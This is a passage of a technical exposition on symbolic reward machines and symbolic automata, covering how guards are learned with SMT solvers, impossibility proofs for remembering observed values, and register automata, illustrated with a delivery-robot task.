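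In the two harder tasks, the method did not reach high performance without the constraints. Constraints on the signs of the rewards were enough, and in the key task the agent learned faster with these alone than with the full set. Zhou and Li suggest that the additional constraints had ruled out some good values. The demonstrations determine only the missing numbers, so the designer still has to supply the machine's states, events and counters.

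## Can the predicates be learned from an agent's experience?

An agent can learn a symbolic reward machine, including its guards, from the observations and rewards of its own episodes. If the observations are whole numbers, the learned guards can be exactly right. If they are real numbers, finite experience only narrows each bound to an interval, so the learned machine usually gives wrong rewards in a thin region next to the true boundary. Some learning algorithms have stronger guarantees, but they rely on help that a robot rarely gets, such as a teacher who always points out the smallest misclassified number.

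### The learning loop

Zhou and Li's algorithm fills in missing numbers in a machine that a designer has already drawn. LSRM, the learning algorithm of Krug and Neider, also learns the states and transitions:

1. Start with a machine that has one state and one self-loop.
2. Run an episode and train the agent with QSRM, using the current machine as if it were the true one.
3. Compare the rewards from the environment with the rewards from the machine. If they agree at every step, go on to the next episode.
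4. If they differ anywhere, store the episode as a counterexample.
5. Ask an SMT solver for a machine that outputs the correct rewards on all stored counterexamples. Try one state first, then two, and so on.
6. Reset the agent's Q-tables and continue with the new machine.

Because the solver tries small machines first, it returns one with as few states as possible. The program doesn't store episodes that agree with the current machine, which keeps the solver's problem small. A later machine may therefore contradict one of these unstored episodes, and the agent then has to encounter a similar one again.

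### What the solver has to satisfy

The solver chooses values for three kinds of variables. The Boolean variable edge(p, φ, q) is true if the machine has a transition from state p to state q with guard φ. The Boolean variable at(e, t, p) is true if the machine is in state p after t steps of counterexample e. The real number reward(p, φ) is the reward for leaving p through φ. Four groups of constraints connect them:

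- No two transitions from the same state have overlapping guards.
- The machine begins every counterexample in its starting state and is in exactly one state at each step.
- If the machine is in p, has a transition from p to q, and the next observation satisfies its guard, then the machine moves to q and outputs the recorded reward.
- At every recorded step, at least one transition applies.

Written as a formula, the third group is

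$$\big(\mathrm{edge}(p,\varphi,q)\wedge\mathrm{at}(e,t,p)\wedge s'\models\varphi\big)\Rightarrow\big(\mathrm{reward}(p,\varphi)=r'\wedge\mathrm{at}(e,t+1,q)\big),$$

where s′ and r′ are the observation and reward that follow step t in counterexample e. The fourth group is necessary because a machine without any transitions would satisfy the other three.

Suppose the delivery robot reads (2, 12) in two stored trips. It gets a reward of 1 in the trip where it has already been to the bay and 0 in the other. In a one-state machine, (2, 12) satisfies only one guard, which gives one reward, so no such machine fits both trips. The solver finds the constraints unsatisfiable, and LSRM tries two states.

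The third group contains one implication for each recorded step, guard and pair of states. Ten counterexamples of 500 steps each, with four states and three guards per state, give 10 × 500 × 3 × 4² = 240,000 implications. The rewards must also match exactly, so LSRM is unsuitable for noisy rewards. If the same event earned 0.98 on one visit and 1.03 on the next, the solver would have to treat the two visits as different situations.

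### Supplied guards and templates

In the first version of LSRM, the user supplies a finite list of formulas that may serve as guards. A program checks in advance which pairs of formulas overlap, so the solver doesn't have to. The agent still has to learn the states, transitions and rewards, but the user would already have told the delivery robot where the bay begins.

In the second version, the user supplies only the shape of the guards. Krug and Neider use boxes, which for the robot have the form

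$$x\ge b_1\;\wedge\; x<b_2\;\wedge\; w\ge b_3\;\wedge\; w<b_4,$$

and the solver may also negate a whole box. It chooses the bounds separately for every guard in every state. The recorded observations are known numbers, so substituting them leaves simple inequalities such as 9 ≥ b₁.

Determinism is harder to guarantee here, because no program can check for overlaps before the bounds are known. One could add the condition that no observation satisfies two guards, but this is a statement about infinitely many observations. It needs a universal quantifier ("for all observations"), which would slow the solver down badly. Krug and Neider avoid the quantifier by building each guard from all the templates of its state. If the templates are ψ₁, …, ψ_f, the guard number i is

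$$\varphi_i=\psi_i\wedge\bigwedge_{j\ne i}\neg\psi_j.$$

Two different guards can never be true at the same time, because φ₁ requires ψ₁ to be true and φ₂ requires it to be false. The solver then only has to ensure that no guard leads to two different states.

This can leave some observations without a guard. If ψ₁ is x ≥ 5 and ψ₂ is x ≥ 8, then φ₁ is 5 ≤ x < 8 and φ₂ is unsatisfiable. A reading of x = 9 satisfies both templates and therefore neither guard. If the stored episodes contain such a reading in this state, the fourth group of constraints forces the solver to choose other bounds. Otherwise, LSRM later adds a self-loop with reward 0 for all observations that no guard covers. The learned machine thus gives no reward for uncovered observations that the stored episodes never contained in that state, which is a reasonable default when rewards are rare.

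The user also has to choose f, the number of templates per state. If f is too small, the search may never end. For instance, if the first step of an episode can give a reward of 0, 1 or 2, the starting state needs three guards, and adding more states does not help. If f is very large, the solver could put a separate small box around every recorded observation, because real-valued readings almost never repeat exactly. A machine with one state would then reproduce all stored rewards without representing anything about the order of events. Limiting the number of guards forces the solver to use states as memory.

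Boxes cannot express a condition such as 2x + w ≤ 30. Krug and Neider note that any formula can in principle serve as a template, so a user could supply a·x + b·w ≤ c with unknown a, b and c. Substituting x = 9 and w = 12 gives the solver 9a + 12b ≤ c, which is still linear in the unknowns. But a more flexible template lets more wrong guards fit the same data.

### Why many bounds fit the same data

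Suppose the robot earns 1 for reaching the bay, which ends the episode. The stored episodes contain five positions:

| Position x | 1.2 | 4.0 | 7.1 | 8.6 | 9.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A reward guard of the form b₁ ≤ x < b₂ fits the data whenever 7.1 < b₁ ≤ 8.6 and b₂ > 9.3. The true lower bound is 8, but the solver may return any of the infinitely many values in that range for b₁. If it returns 8.6, the machine wrongly gives no reward for values between 8 and 8.6, and if it returns 7.2, the machine wrongly rewards values from 7.2 to 8.

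The correct guard might depend on load rather than position. If the robot was empty at the first three positions and carried 12 kg at the last two, the guard w ≥ 5 fits just as well. The agent would have to visit the bay empty, or carry a load elsewhere, to find out which guard is correct.

More experience narrows the range of possible bounds, but more and more slowly. If the robot's positions are spread evenly over the 10-metre corridor, it lands in an error region ε metres wide about once every 10/ε steps. That is 1,000 steps for a region 1 cm wide and 10,000 for one 1 mm wide.

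With whole-number positions, the problem disappears once the robot has read 7 without a reward and 8 with one. Any b₁ between 7 and 8, except 7 itself, is then correct for every reading the robot can get.

### What the agent learned in the office

The experiments with LSRM used the same environments as those with QSRM. In the discrete office, agents trained with LSRM reached the highest possible score, whether the user supplied formulas or only templates. In the continuous environments, they scored well but not optimally, which was also the case when Krug and Neider gave agents the true machine.

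Krug and Neider also compared the learned machines with the true one for the task of visiting both inner offices and returning, which gives rewards of 1, 2 and 10. With supplied formulas, the learned machines had one state fewer than the true machine in both versions of the office. The missing state was the separate final state after the reward of 10, which makes no difference to the agent because the episode ends there.

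With templates, the discrete machine had different bounds from the true one but gave the same reward at every whole-number position. The continuous machine was slightly wrong. Judging by the numbers Krug and Neider report, the true guard for the first reward is the square from 5 to 6 in both directions, while the learned box runs from about 4.99995 to 6.00046 in x and from 5.00201 to 6.0000005 in y. A robot inside the office at y = 5.001 therefore gets no reward from the learned machine.

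Their formula for the region of wrong rewards joins the conditions on x and y with "and", which gives only four tiny corners. Two boxes with these edges differ along the whole length of each edge, so they probably meant the strips along the edges. The strips have a total area of about 0.0025 in an office of 15 × 11 = 165, or roughly one position in 65,000. Errors this small hardly affect the agent's score, but they can still disrupt training, because a single episode that touches a strip makes LSRM call the solver and discard everything the agent has learned about how to act.

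### Does the convergence theorem cover real numbers?

Krug and Neider prove that LSRM converges to a machine that is almost surely equivalent to the true one, meaning that the two give different rewards only on a set of episodes with probability zero. They assume that the supplied formulas or templates can express the true guards and that the agent observes every sequence of states infinitely often.

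The proof starts from an episode τ with positive probability on which the learned and true machines disagree. The agent will eventually experience τ, LSRM will store it, and all later machines will be correct on it. If only finitely many episodes are possible, LSRM will eventually have no more corrections to make.

In a continuous environment, there may be no such τ. If the robot's wheels slip by a random real-valued distance at each step, every exact sequence of positions has probability zero. The machines may disagree on a range of episodes that has positive probability, even though no single episode in it does. The agent also cannot observe every sequence, since there are uncountably many. The assumption can hold in a continuous environment without randomness if the start is fixed and there are finitely many actions, because only countably many episodes are then possible.

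For supplied formulas, a different argument gives the same conclusion even with random slips. The solver never needs more states than the true machine has, so there are only finitely many ways to arrange the transitions. Each new counterexample either permanently rules out one of these arrangements or fixes a transition's reward that was still undetermined, so the machine stops changing after finitely many corrections. If it still disagreed with the environment on a set of episodes with positive probability, an agent that keeps exploring would eventually experience one of them and trigger another correction.

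This argument fails for templates because there are infinitely many possible bounds. In the corridor example, each correction removes part of the remaining range, so the error shrinks towards zero but need not reach it in finitely many episodes. This matches the experiments, in which LSRM found an equivalent machine for the continuous office with supplied formulas but not with templates. Krug and Neider point out that their theorem concerns the limit, while training stops after finitely many episodes. But for environments with continuous randomness, the proof doesn't establish the result even in the limit.

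### Learners that can ask questions

An agent using LSRM sees only the episodes it produces, and nobody tells it when its machine is right. Much of the theory of learning automata, by contrast, assumes a teacher who answers two kinds of questions. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a word belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a word that the automaton classifies wrongly. Angluin's algorithm L\* (1987) learns any finite automaton efficiently from these answers. But it tests every letter in every state, which is impossible with an infinite alphabet.

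*Learning Regular Languages over Large Ordered Alphabets* (Mens and Maler, 2015) adapts L\* to alphabets of numbers. The learner tests only the smallest letter in each new state and assumes at first that all other letters behave the same way. When the automaton is wrong, the teacher always returns the shortest word that shows the error, choosing the first in dictionary order if there are several.

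In their example, the letters are the real numbers from 0 up to but not including 100. The learner finds that the language contains the one-letter word 0 and guesses that it contains every other one-letter word too. The teacher returns 50, the smallest number for which the guess is wrong. The guess is therefore right for every number below 50, and the learner knows that the boundary is exactly at 50. A teacher of this kind would tell the delivery robot the number 8.

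The number of queries then depends on the automaton, not on the size of the alphabet. With n states and at most m transitions per state, the learner needs on the order of mn equivalence queries and mn² membership queries. For a similar language over the whole numbers from 1 to 100, L\* needs about 1,000 queries and the new algorithm needs 17.

The method also works for pairs of numbers if the boundaries are staircase-shaped. In one example, the counterexamples (45, 50), (60, 0) and (0, 70) are the three corners of a boundary, and every pair that is at least as large as one of them in both components lies beyond it. The learner needed 20 membership queries and 17 counterexamples for the whole automaton. A diagonal boundary such as 2x + w = 30 would have infinitely many corners.

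Mens and Maler call this teacher too strong to be realistic. They suggest testing on random words instead and accepting an automaton that is right on most of them, with slightly imprecise boundaries. LSRM produced such a machine in the continuous office, but with no guarantee of how often it would be wrong.

*Inferring Symbolic Automata* (Fisman, Frenkel and Zilles, 2021) reports later work in which a learner uses binary search instead of relying on a helpful teacher. In the corridor example, the bound lies between 7.1 and 8.6. Testing the middle of the remaining range 11 times narrows it to less than 1 mm, whereas a robot that moves at random needs about 10,000 steps to notice an error of that size. A real robot can run some of these tests by driving to the chosen position. LSRM does not do this because its agent explores to find rewards, not to locate boundaries.

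### How learnability depends on the guards

*Learning Symbolic Automata* (Drews and D'Antoni) separates finding the states from finding the guards. A version of L\* finds the states and groups the letters tested in each state by the state they lead to. A partitioning function then turns these finite groups into guards that do not overlap and together cover the whole alphabet. For the groups {0} and {51}, it might return [0, 51) and [51, ∞). To use a new kind of guard, a programmer only has to supply a new partitioning function.

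Whether the learner finishes depends on the guards and on which counterexamples the teacher returns. When the guards are intervals and the teacher always returns the smallest counterexample, the number of corrections depends only on the number of intervals. If the teacher may return any counterexample, the learner still finishes when the alphabet is the whole numbers, but the number of corrections can grow with the distance between the smallest and largest bounds.

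For linear arithmetic over the rational numbers, Drews and D'Antoni show that the learner finishes whatever counterexamples it receives, if it tries all possible guards in a fixed order and returns the first one that fits. One counterexample rules out each wrong guard, and only finitely many guards come before the right one. If the order puts whole numbers before fractions, the learner in the corridor example guesses 8 immediately, because it is the only whole number between 7.1 and 8.6. A version of LSRM that preferred simple numbers could therefore find such bounds exactly. But if the true bound were 7.9314, the learner would first have to rule out many simpler numbers, and each of them could take a long time.

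Partitioning functions for single numbers can also be combined into one for pairs, but this multiplies the number of examples needed. On Mens and Maler's two-dimensional example, the combined function needed 28 equivalence and 43 membership queries, compared with 18 and 20 for their specialised algorithm. A partitioning function that Drews and D’Antoni wrote specifically for pairs needed 19 and 30.

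### Learning from a fixed set of examples

Sometimes the learner can't ask questions and only receives a list of words, each marked as inside or outside the language. No algorithm can find the right automaton from every such list, since the list may leave out something essential. Fisman and colleagues therefore ask whether every automaton has a characteristic sample, a list from which a fast learner can find an equivalent automaton, even after more correctly marked words are added. The sample's size must be at most polynomial in the size of the automaton. A stronger version of the definition also requires that a fast program can construct the sample from the automaton.

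They prove that symbolic automata with interval guards, including those over the real numbers, meet this stronger definition. The sample contains the exact left end of every interval, such as the letters 0 and 8 for the guards [0, 8) and [8, ∞). The learner starts a new interval at the smallest letter that behaves differently. A robot with a real-valued position sensor will almost certainly never read exactly 8, so it will almost certainly not get such a sample from its own experience. The theorem guarantees success when someone who knows the boundaries chooses the examples.

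The result does not extend to all algebras. Automata whose guards are formulas over true-or-false labels do not meet the stronger definition unless P = NP, which would mean that a large class of problems most computer scientists believe to be hard have fast algorithms. For any formula φ, there is an automaton that accepts exactly the one-letter words satisfying φ. If φ is satisfiable, the sample for this automaton must contain an accepted word, because otherwise the learner could not distinguish φ from a formula that is always false. A fast program for constructing these samples could therefore be used to decide quickly whether any propositional formula is satisfiable, which is a standard example of such a hard problem.

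An infinite alphabet of numbers can be easier to learn from than a finite alphabet of labels. Because numbers are ordered, one well-chosen example can determine how an automaton treats a whole interval. The combinations of 20 labels don't have this order, and an arbitrary formula may treat each combination differently from similar ones.

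## Why can a symbolic automaton not remember or compare the values it reads?

No learning algorithm can find a symbolic automaton for Task B or Task C, because no such automaton exists. The guards divide infinitely many possible weights into finitely many cells, and the automaton behaves the same way after reading any two weights in the same cell. A designer can get around this by rounding the weights, which changes the task, or by adding remembered readings to the observation, which moves the memory into a program outside the automaton.

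### Task B: two weights in one cell

In Task B, the weight the robot reads on reaching the base must equal the weight it read on reaching the bay. Suppose some SFA accepts exactly the trips that meet this condition.

1. The automaton has finitely many guards, so its minterms divide the letters into finitely many cells.
2. There are infinitely many letters of the form (9, w). Two of them, (9, u) and (9, v) with u ≠ v, must therefore lie in the same cell.
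3. The trip (9, u), (1, u) meets the condition, so the automaton has an accepting run on it.
4. The letter (9, v) satisfies the same guards as (9, u). The automaton can therefore take the same two transitions on the trip (9, v), (1, u), and it accepts this trip too.
5. The two weights in this trip differ, so the automaton should have rejected it.

The argument also covers nondeterministic automata, because step 4 needs only one accepting run. D'Antoni and Veanes illustrate the central step with an automaton whose guards test whether a number is positive and whether it is odd. Replacing a 1 with a 3 anywhere in a word does not change whether the automaton accepts it.

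Adding more guards doesn't solve the problem. The guard w < 12.5 would separate the weights 12 and 13, which share a cell, but the number of cells would still be finite, so some other pair of weights would share one. D'Antoni, Ferreira and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Register Automata*, give a similar example, the sequences of even integers whose first and last numbers are equal. An SFA can check that every number is even, but not that the first and last are equal.

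The same holds for a symbolic reward machine that should output 1 when the robot returns with the right weight. The machine skips the first observation, so we put (5, 0) in front of both trips. The machine then outputs the same reward at the end of both trips, so it either rewards the wrong one or fails to reward the right one.

### Task C: swapping two weights

Task C requires that the weight never rises. Again there must be two weights u < v for which (5, u) and (5, v) lie in the same cell. The weight falls on the trip (5, v), (5, u) and rises on the trip (5, u), (5, v). Both trips consist of the same cell twice, so the automaton accepts both or rejects both. With the guards of Task A, for instance, an automaton gives the same result for a drop from 18 to 12 kg as for a rise from 12 to 18 kg.

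Even if the rule allows a small rise in weight, the automaton can't enforce an exact limit on it. Suppose the limit is 1 kg per step. The trip (5, v), (5, v + 1) is then permitted and the trip (5, u), (5, v + 1) is not, but the automaton accepts both or rejects both.

### A second proof, by counting states

Nerode's test from the first section gives a proof that does not use guards. The continuation (1, u) completes Task B after the word (9, u), but not after (9, v) for any v ≠ u. A deterministic automaton for Task B would therefore need a different state for each of the infinitely many first weights. Nondeterministic SFAs cannot do the task either, since each has an equivalent deterministic one. The same argument applies to Task C, because the continuation (5, v) separates (5, u) from (5, v) whenever u < v.

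Vaandrager and Midya (2020), in *A Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Register Automata and Symbolic Trace Languages*, describe the classical theorem as constructing an automaton whose states are the classes of equivalent words. In Task B, every first weight has its own class.

This proof also covers machines with infinitely many transitions. Read literally, Krug and Neider's definition of a symbolic reward machine allows them, because it requires a finite set of states but not a finite set of transitions. Such a machine could have a separate guard w = c for every real number c. Each weight would then have its own cell and the first proof would fail, but finitely many states still could not record which weight the machine had read. Nobody could write such a machine down, so this case matters only for the proof.

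The same counting argument gives a minimum number of states when the alphabet is finite. A scale that reports whole grams from 0 to 20 kg has 20,001 possible readings. A deterministic automaton can then solve Task B exactly, but it needs at least 20,001 states.

### Which comparisons are possible

A guard can compare a reading with a constant, as in w ≤ 20, or with another component of the same observation, as in w ≤ 2x. No finite combination of separate conditions on x and on w is equivalent to w ≤ 2x, but a guard can still test it because x and w arrive in the same letter.

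A symbolic automaton can also check some conditions that involve two steps. Suppose a robot that reads more than 10 kg at the bay must later read at least 5 kg at the base. The automaton needs two states for the way back, one for trips with more than 10 kg at the bay and one for all others. The state stores only the answer to a yes-or-no question about the weight, not the weight itself.

Veanes, Bjørner and colleagues (2017), in *Monadic Decomposition*, call a relation between two values monadic if it can be written as a finite list of alternatives, each consisting of a condition on the first value and a separate condition on the second. For a relation R and a first value u, let R(u) be the set of second values that R permits alongside u. They prove that R is monadic exactly when there are finitely many different sets R(u).

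| Condition on a first weight u and a later weight v | Permitted values of v | Number of different sets |
|---|---|---|
| if u > 10, then v ≥ 5 | v ≥ 5, or any weight | 2 |
| u + v ≤ 30, in whole kilograms | 0 to 30 − u, or none | 32 |
| u + v ≤ 30, in real numbers | 0 to 30 − u, or none | infinitely many |
| v = u (Task B) | only u | infinitely many |
| v ≤ u (one step of Task C) | 0 to u | infinitely many |

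By Nerode's test, a deterministic automaton needs a separate state for each of these sets. If there are finitely many, those states are enough to record what the second reading has to satisfy. A similar result holds for relations between whole words over a finite alphabet. *Monadic Decomposability of Regular Relations* (2019) recounts that if each pair is written as the first word backwards, then a separator, then the second word, the resulting language is regular exactly when the relation is monadic.

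A condition that appears to compare letters may therefore be equivalent to a separate test on each one. The text encoding UTF-8 represents some characters as two bytes. Veanes and colleagues start from a guard that checks such a pair with one formula over both bytes. Their procedure reduces it to two separate conditions, that the first byte lies between 194 and 223 and that the second lies between 128 and 191. An ordinary SFA can check these with two consecutive transitions.

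Splitting a condition into separate tests on x and y can take many alternatives. *Monadic Decomposition in Integer Linear Arithmetic (Technical Report)* (Hague, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives x + y ≥ 2 over the whole numbers from 0 upwards as an easy case. It holds if x ≥ 2, if y ≥ 2, or if both are at least 1. The condition x + y ≤ 1,024 also splits, but it needs at least 1,025 alternatives, because no alternative can cover two of the 1,025 pairs that add up to exactly 1,024. For example, an alternative that allowed both (500, 524) and (501, 523) would also allow (501, 524), which adds up to 1,025, because it tests x and y separately.

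A designer can run a program to check whether a condition splits before trying to build an automaton for it. Hague and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete for quantifier-free formulas of integer linear arithmetic, about as hard as proving that a propositional formula is unsatisfiable. *Ramsey Quantifiers in Linear Arithmetics* (2023) gives the same result for linear arithmetic over the real numbers, the logic that Krug and Neider use for guards. For some other logics, no program can decide whether a condition splits. The general procedure of Veanes and colleagues finds a suitable list if one exists and otherwise runs forever.

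### More powerful guards and longer transitions

A richer logic for the guards does not help, because neither proof uses any property of arithmetic. The guards could contain products, sines or a trained neural network, and each would still pick out a set of single letters. Finitely many such sets still divide the alphabet into finitely many cells. In D'Antoni and Veanes's definition of the algebra that an SMT solver provides, each formula has one free variable, which stands for the current letter. If that letter is a tuple, the formula can refer to all of its components, but it has no variable for an earlier letter.

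One way to supply the missing variable is to let a transition read several letters at once. D'Antoni and Veanes call the resulting machines symbolic extended finite automata. The guards of these machines can, for example, require two adjacent letters to be equal, which no SFA can check.

These automata still cannot perform Task C. A transition that reads two letters can compare the first weight with the second, and the next transition can compare the third with the fourth, but neither compares the second with the third. No other arrangement of transitions works either. Suppose that every transition reads at most k letters, and consider trips in which the weight stays at some value c for k + 1 steps. All of these trips satisfy Task C, and each accepting run must pass through a state partway through the trip. Since there are infinitely many values of c but only finitely many states and positions,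 some two weights c < d have accepting runs that pass through the same state at the same position. The automaton then also accepts the first part of the trip at weight c followed by the rest of the trip at weight d, although the weight rises.

A second automaton that starts one step later could check the pairs that the first one misses. Task C is the intersection of the two automata's languages, but extended automata are not closed under intersection, so a single extended automaton for it may not exist. D'Antoni and Veanes add that no program can decide whether two extended automata are equivalent, or even whether they accept any word in common. If each part of a guard may mention only one of the letters, extended automata recognize the same languages as SFAs.

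### Paying out the observed value

Unlike a symbolic reward machine with finitely many fixed rewards, a general reward machine can reward the robot in proportion to the load it is carrying when it reaches the base. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a definition in which each machine state selects a reward function of the current step (s, a, s′).

Even a general reward machine cannot give a reward equal to the weight that the robot read at the bay if the robot has unloaded everything on the way. Neither s nor s′ contains that number any more. The machine has finitely many states, so it has only finitely many reward functions, and these give only finitely many different rewards for the same last step. The ability to output a value that the agent currently observes therefore does not include the ability to remember one.

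### Rounding the weights

If no load exceeds 20 kg, a designer can divide the range into 40 bins of 0.5 kg each and have the automaton remember only the bin. The automaton for Task B then has 43 states: one for the way to the bay, 40 for the way back, and the states *done* and *failed*. For example, the guard x ≥ 8 ∧ 12 ≤ w < 12.5 leads to the state for the bin from 12 to 12.5 kg. From there, the guard x ≤ 2 ∧ 12 ≤ w < 12.5 leads to *done*, and any other weight at the base leads to *failed*.

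The number of states grows quickly if the automaton has to remember several weights at once.

| Precision | One remembered weight | Three remembered weights |
|---|---|---|
| bins of 0.5 kg | 40 | 64,000 |
| bins of 0.1 kg | 200 | 8,000,000 |
| whole grams | 20,001 | about 8 × 10¹² |

D'Antoni and colleagues measured the same kind of growth in automata for text patterns, where remembering one more digit made the SFA about ten times as large.

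Large machines also make learning slower. With QSRM, remembering three weights would require 64,000 table updates per step, even with the coarsest bins. With LSRM, the solver has to handle more implications. In the earlier example, ten stored episodes and a machine with four states produced 240,000 implications. The rounded machine for Task B has 43 states and needs at least 41 guards in its starting state, one for each bin and one for staying there. If every state had 41 guards, the same ten episodes would produce about 379 million.

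Rounding also changes which trips the automaton accepts. Readings of 12.0 and 12.4 kg fall in the same bin, so the automaton accepts the trip. An agent that benefits from a lighter load could learn to drop almost half a kilogram on the way. Readings of 12.49 and 12.51 kg fall in different bins, so the automaton rejects the trip, although the 20-gram difference might be measurement error.

A better rule for a real scale is to accept the same bin or a neighbouring one. The automaton then accepts all pairs that differ by at most 0.5 kg and rejects all that differ by 1 kg or more. For differences between these limits, the answer depends on where the bins begin: it accepts 12.0 and 12.9 kg but rejects 12.4 and 13.0 kg. If either answer is acceptable in this range, 43 states are enough for a useful version of Task B. The impossibility proof applies only if the task has a sharp limit.

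For Task C, rounding can make the automaton accept an incorrect trip but never reject a correct one. The automaton remembers the current bin and rejects the trip when the weight moves to a higher one. If the weight never rises, neither does the bin. The automaton misses rises within a bin, such as from 12.0 to 12.4 kg, but these can't add up to a large increase, because it rejects the trip if the weight rises above the lowest bin it has reached.

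### Putting the memory into the observation

Another option is to change the letters. A small program between the environment and the automaton, usually called a wrapper, can add the previous weight p to each observation, which becomes (x, w, p). In the first step, it sets p equal to w. Task C then needs only two states:

| State | Guard | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| *no rise* (start, final) | w ≤ p | *no rise* |
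| | w > p | *failed* |
| *failed* | ⊤ | *failed* |

A guard can always compare two components of one letter, as w ≤ p does. For an ordinary reward machine, a labelling function that reads the whole step can replace the wrapper. The agent doesn't need p in its own input, because it already observes the current weight, and only this weight and the next one determine whether the next step breaks the rule. Task C is therefore just beyond symbolic reward machines, whose guards read s′ but not s.

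Task B needs more than the previous reading, because the robot may take any number of steps between the bay and the base. A longer window of past readings has the same problem. A window of 100 states, the length that Krug and Neider's baseline network received, would no longer contain the bay reading after a return trip of 100 steps or more.

The wrapper must instead save the weight m when the robot first reaches the bay and include it in every later observation. The automaton can then use the guard x ≤ 2 ∧ w = m. But the wrapper has to store where the bay begins and whether the robot has already been there, so part of the task is now specified in separate code. If the operator moves the edge of the bay from 8 to 7.5 metres, somebody has to change both the guards and the wrapper.

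The agent also has to observe m, because the reward for returning with 10 kg depends on it. With whole-number positions from 0 to 10 and weights from 0 to 20, there are 11 × 21 = 231 different observations. Adding m raises this to 4,851, and each machine state needs a Q-table that covers all of them. Zhou and Li's machines take this approach to the extreme by letting guards read the whole trajectory.

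Proofs about the automaton also become weaker. For example, a designer might ask whether the two-state automaton for Task C can accept a trip that starts with at most 5 kg and later reaches 10 kg. The correct answer is no, since the weight would have to rise. But the emptiness check finds the word (5, 4, 4), (5, 10, 12), which the automaton accepts because both letters satisfy w ≤ p. The wrapper could never produce this word, because the second letter gives the previous weight as 12, while the weight in the first letter is 4.

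To exclude such words, the solver needs the rule that p in each letter equals w in the letter before. This rule equates readings from different steps, and by the argument for Task B no symbolic automaton can enforce it. A proof about the original task must therefore model the wrapper and its stored value.

### Why this is not the same as being unable to count

Finite automata also cannot count without limit, even when their alphabet is finite. Ordinary reward machines have the same restriction because they rely on histories that, according to *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024), a regular language can represent.

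If no trip has more than 1,000 steps, an automaton with enough states can count all visits exactly, but Task B remains impossible even for trips of two steps. If the scale instead has only finitely many readings, Task B becomes possible, but unlimited counting is still impossible.

Adding one ability also does not provide the other. Raya's extended automata can compare the number of steps in the bay with the number at the base. But replacing (9, u) with another letter (9, v) from the same cell changes none of their counts, so they still cannot do Task B.

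Vaandrager and Midya give an automaton with a single register that compares each number with the one before it. Such registers can only hold values that the automaton has read. On trips made up only of the letters (9, 12) and (1, 12), there are finitely many ways to fill the registers, so the machine behaves like a finite automaton and cannot check whether the two letters occur equally often. Register operations are deliberately restricted. *The single-use restriction for register automata and transducers over infinite alphabets* (2024) points out that with arbitrary operations, such a machine could recognise every language, including the language of words whose length is prime.

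## What is gained and lost when an automaton can store values?

An automaton can check Task B exactly, with only eight states, if it can store the weight it reads at the bay and compare it with the weight it reads at the base. Such an automaton also takes little computation to run, but it is much harder to analyse. If it can only compare values for equality, a program can still decide whether it accepts at least one word, although the time needed grows steeply with the number of stored values. If it can also do arithmetic with stored values, no program can decide this in general.

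### Register automata

Kaminski and Francez introduced the basic model in 1994 as finite-memory automata, which most people now call register automata. A register automaton has finitely many states and finitely many registers, each of which holds one letter. On a transition, it can test whether the current letter equals the content of a register, and it can store the letter in a register, overwriting the previous content.

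The impossibility proofs of the previous section don't apply to register automata. A register automaton's next step depends on its configuration, meaning its state and the contents of its registers. It has finitely many states but infinitely many configurations, so it can be in the same state after reading 12 as after reading 13 and still treat the next letter differently.

However, the original register automata have no guards, so they cannot test whether a weight is below 20. Suppose such an automaton accepts a word that contains the weight 12, and no register held 12 at the start. If we replace every 12 with a number that occurs neither in the word nor in the starting registers, say 25, every equality test gives the same result, so the automaton accepts the new word too. A register that starts with the value 20 allows the test "equals 20", but "below 20" would need a register for each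 of infinitely many numbers.

### Guards and registers together

The symbolic register automata of D'Antoni and colleagues have both guards and registers. Their transitions have the form

$$p \xrightarrow{\;\varphi\,/\,E,\,I,\,U\;} q,$$

where φ is a guard and E, I and U are sets of registers. The automaton can take the transition on a letter a if a satisfies φ, equals the content of every register in E and differs from the content of every register in I. It then stores a in every register in U. An SFA is the special case without registers, and an ordinary register automaton is the special case in which every guard is ⊤.

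No symbolic register automaton over pairs can do Task B, because a register stores a whole letter. If the automaton stores (9, 12) at the bay, the letter (1, 12) at the base does not equal the stored letter. The proof for SFAs still works if we choose letters (9, u) and (9, v) that no register holds at the start, because every equality test then gives the same result on both trips.

We can solve this by feeding the automaton the two numbers one after the other, so that a trip becomes the word x₁ w₁ x₂ w₂ and so on. One register r is then enough. In the table, a is the current letter.

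| State | Guard | Register | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *to bay, position* (start) | a < 8 | | *to bay, weight* |
| | a ≥ 8 | | *at bay, weight* |
| *to bay, weight* | ⊤ | | *to bay, position* |
| *at bay, weight* | ⊤ | store a in r | *to base, position* |
| *to base, position* | a > 2 | | *to base, weight* |
| | a ≤ 2 | | *at base, weight* |
| *to base, weight* | ⊤ | | *to base, position* |
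| *at base, weight* | ⊤ | a equals r | *done* |
| | ⊤ | a differs from r | *failed* |
| *done* (final) | ⊤ | | *done* |
| *failed* | ⊤ | | *failed* |

On the trip (9, 12), (6, 12), (1, 12), the automaton reads 9, 12, 6, 12, 1, 12. It stores the first 12 in r, ignores the second, and accepts because the third equals r. On the trip (9, 12), (5, 11), (1, 10), it rejects because 10 differs from the stored 12.

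The designer can add the weight limit from Task A by replacing ⊤ with a ≤ 20 in the states that read a weight and sending heavier loads to *failed*. An SFA cannot express the combined task because of the comparison, and an ordinary register automaton cannot express it because of the limits.

### When satisfiable guards are jointly impossible

The emptiness check for SFAs works because the choice of one letter does not restrict the others. With registers, it does.

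In an example over the integers from D'Antoni and colleagues, the first transition reads and stores a nonzero multiple of 3. The second must read the same number again, but its guard allows only multiples of 5 from 0 to 10. Each guard is satisfiable on its own, the first by 3 and the second by 5. No number satisfies both, because the smallest positive multiple of 3 and 5 is 15. The automaton therefore accepts no word, even though its diagram contains a path to the final state.

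Their solution, called normalisation, records which minterm the content of each register belongs to:

1. Compute the minterms of all guards. The two guards in the example give three, which contain for instance the numbers 3, 5 and 1.
2. Make a copy of each state for every way of assigning a minterm, or "empty", to each register.
3. Split each transition into one transition per minterm of its guard. If the letter must equal the content of r, keep only the transition for the minterm recorded for r.
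4. If the letter must differ from all registers, keep the transition only if its minterm contains more letters than the registers already hold from it.
5. Search the remaining graph for a path to a final state.

In the example, r holds a letter from the minterm of 3 after the first step. The second transition needs a letter from the minterm of 5, so the algorithm drops that transition and no path remains.

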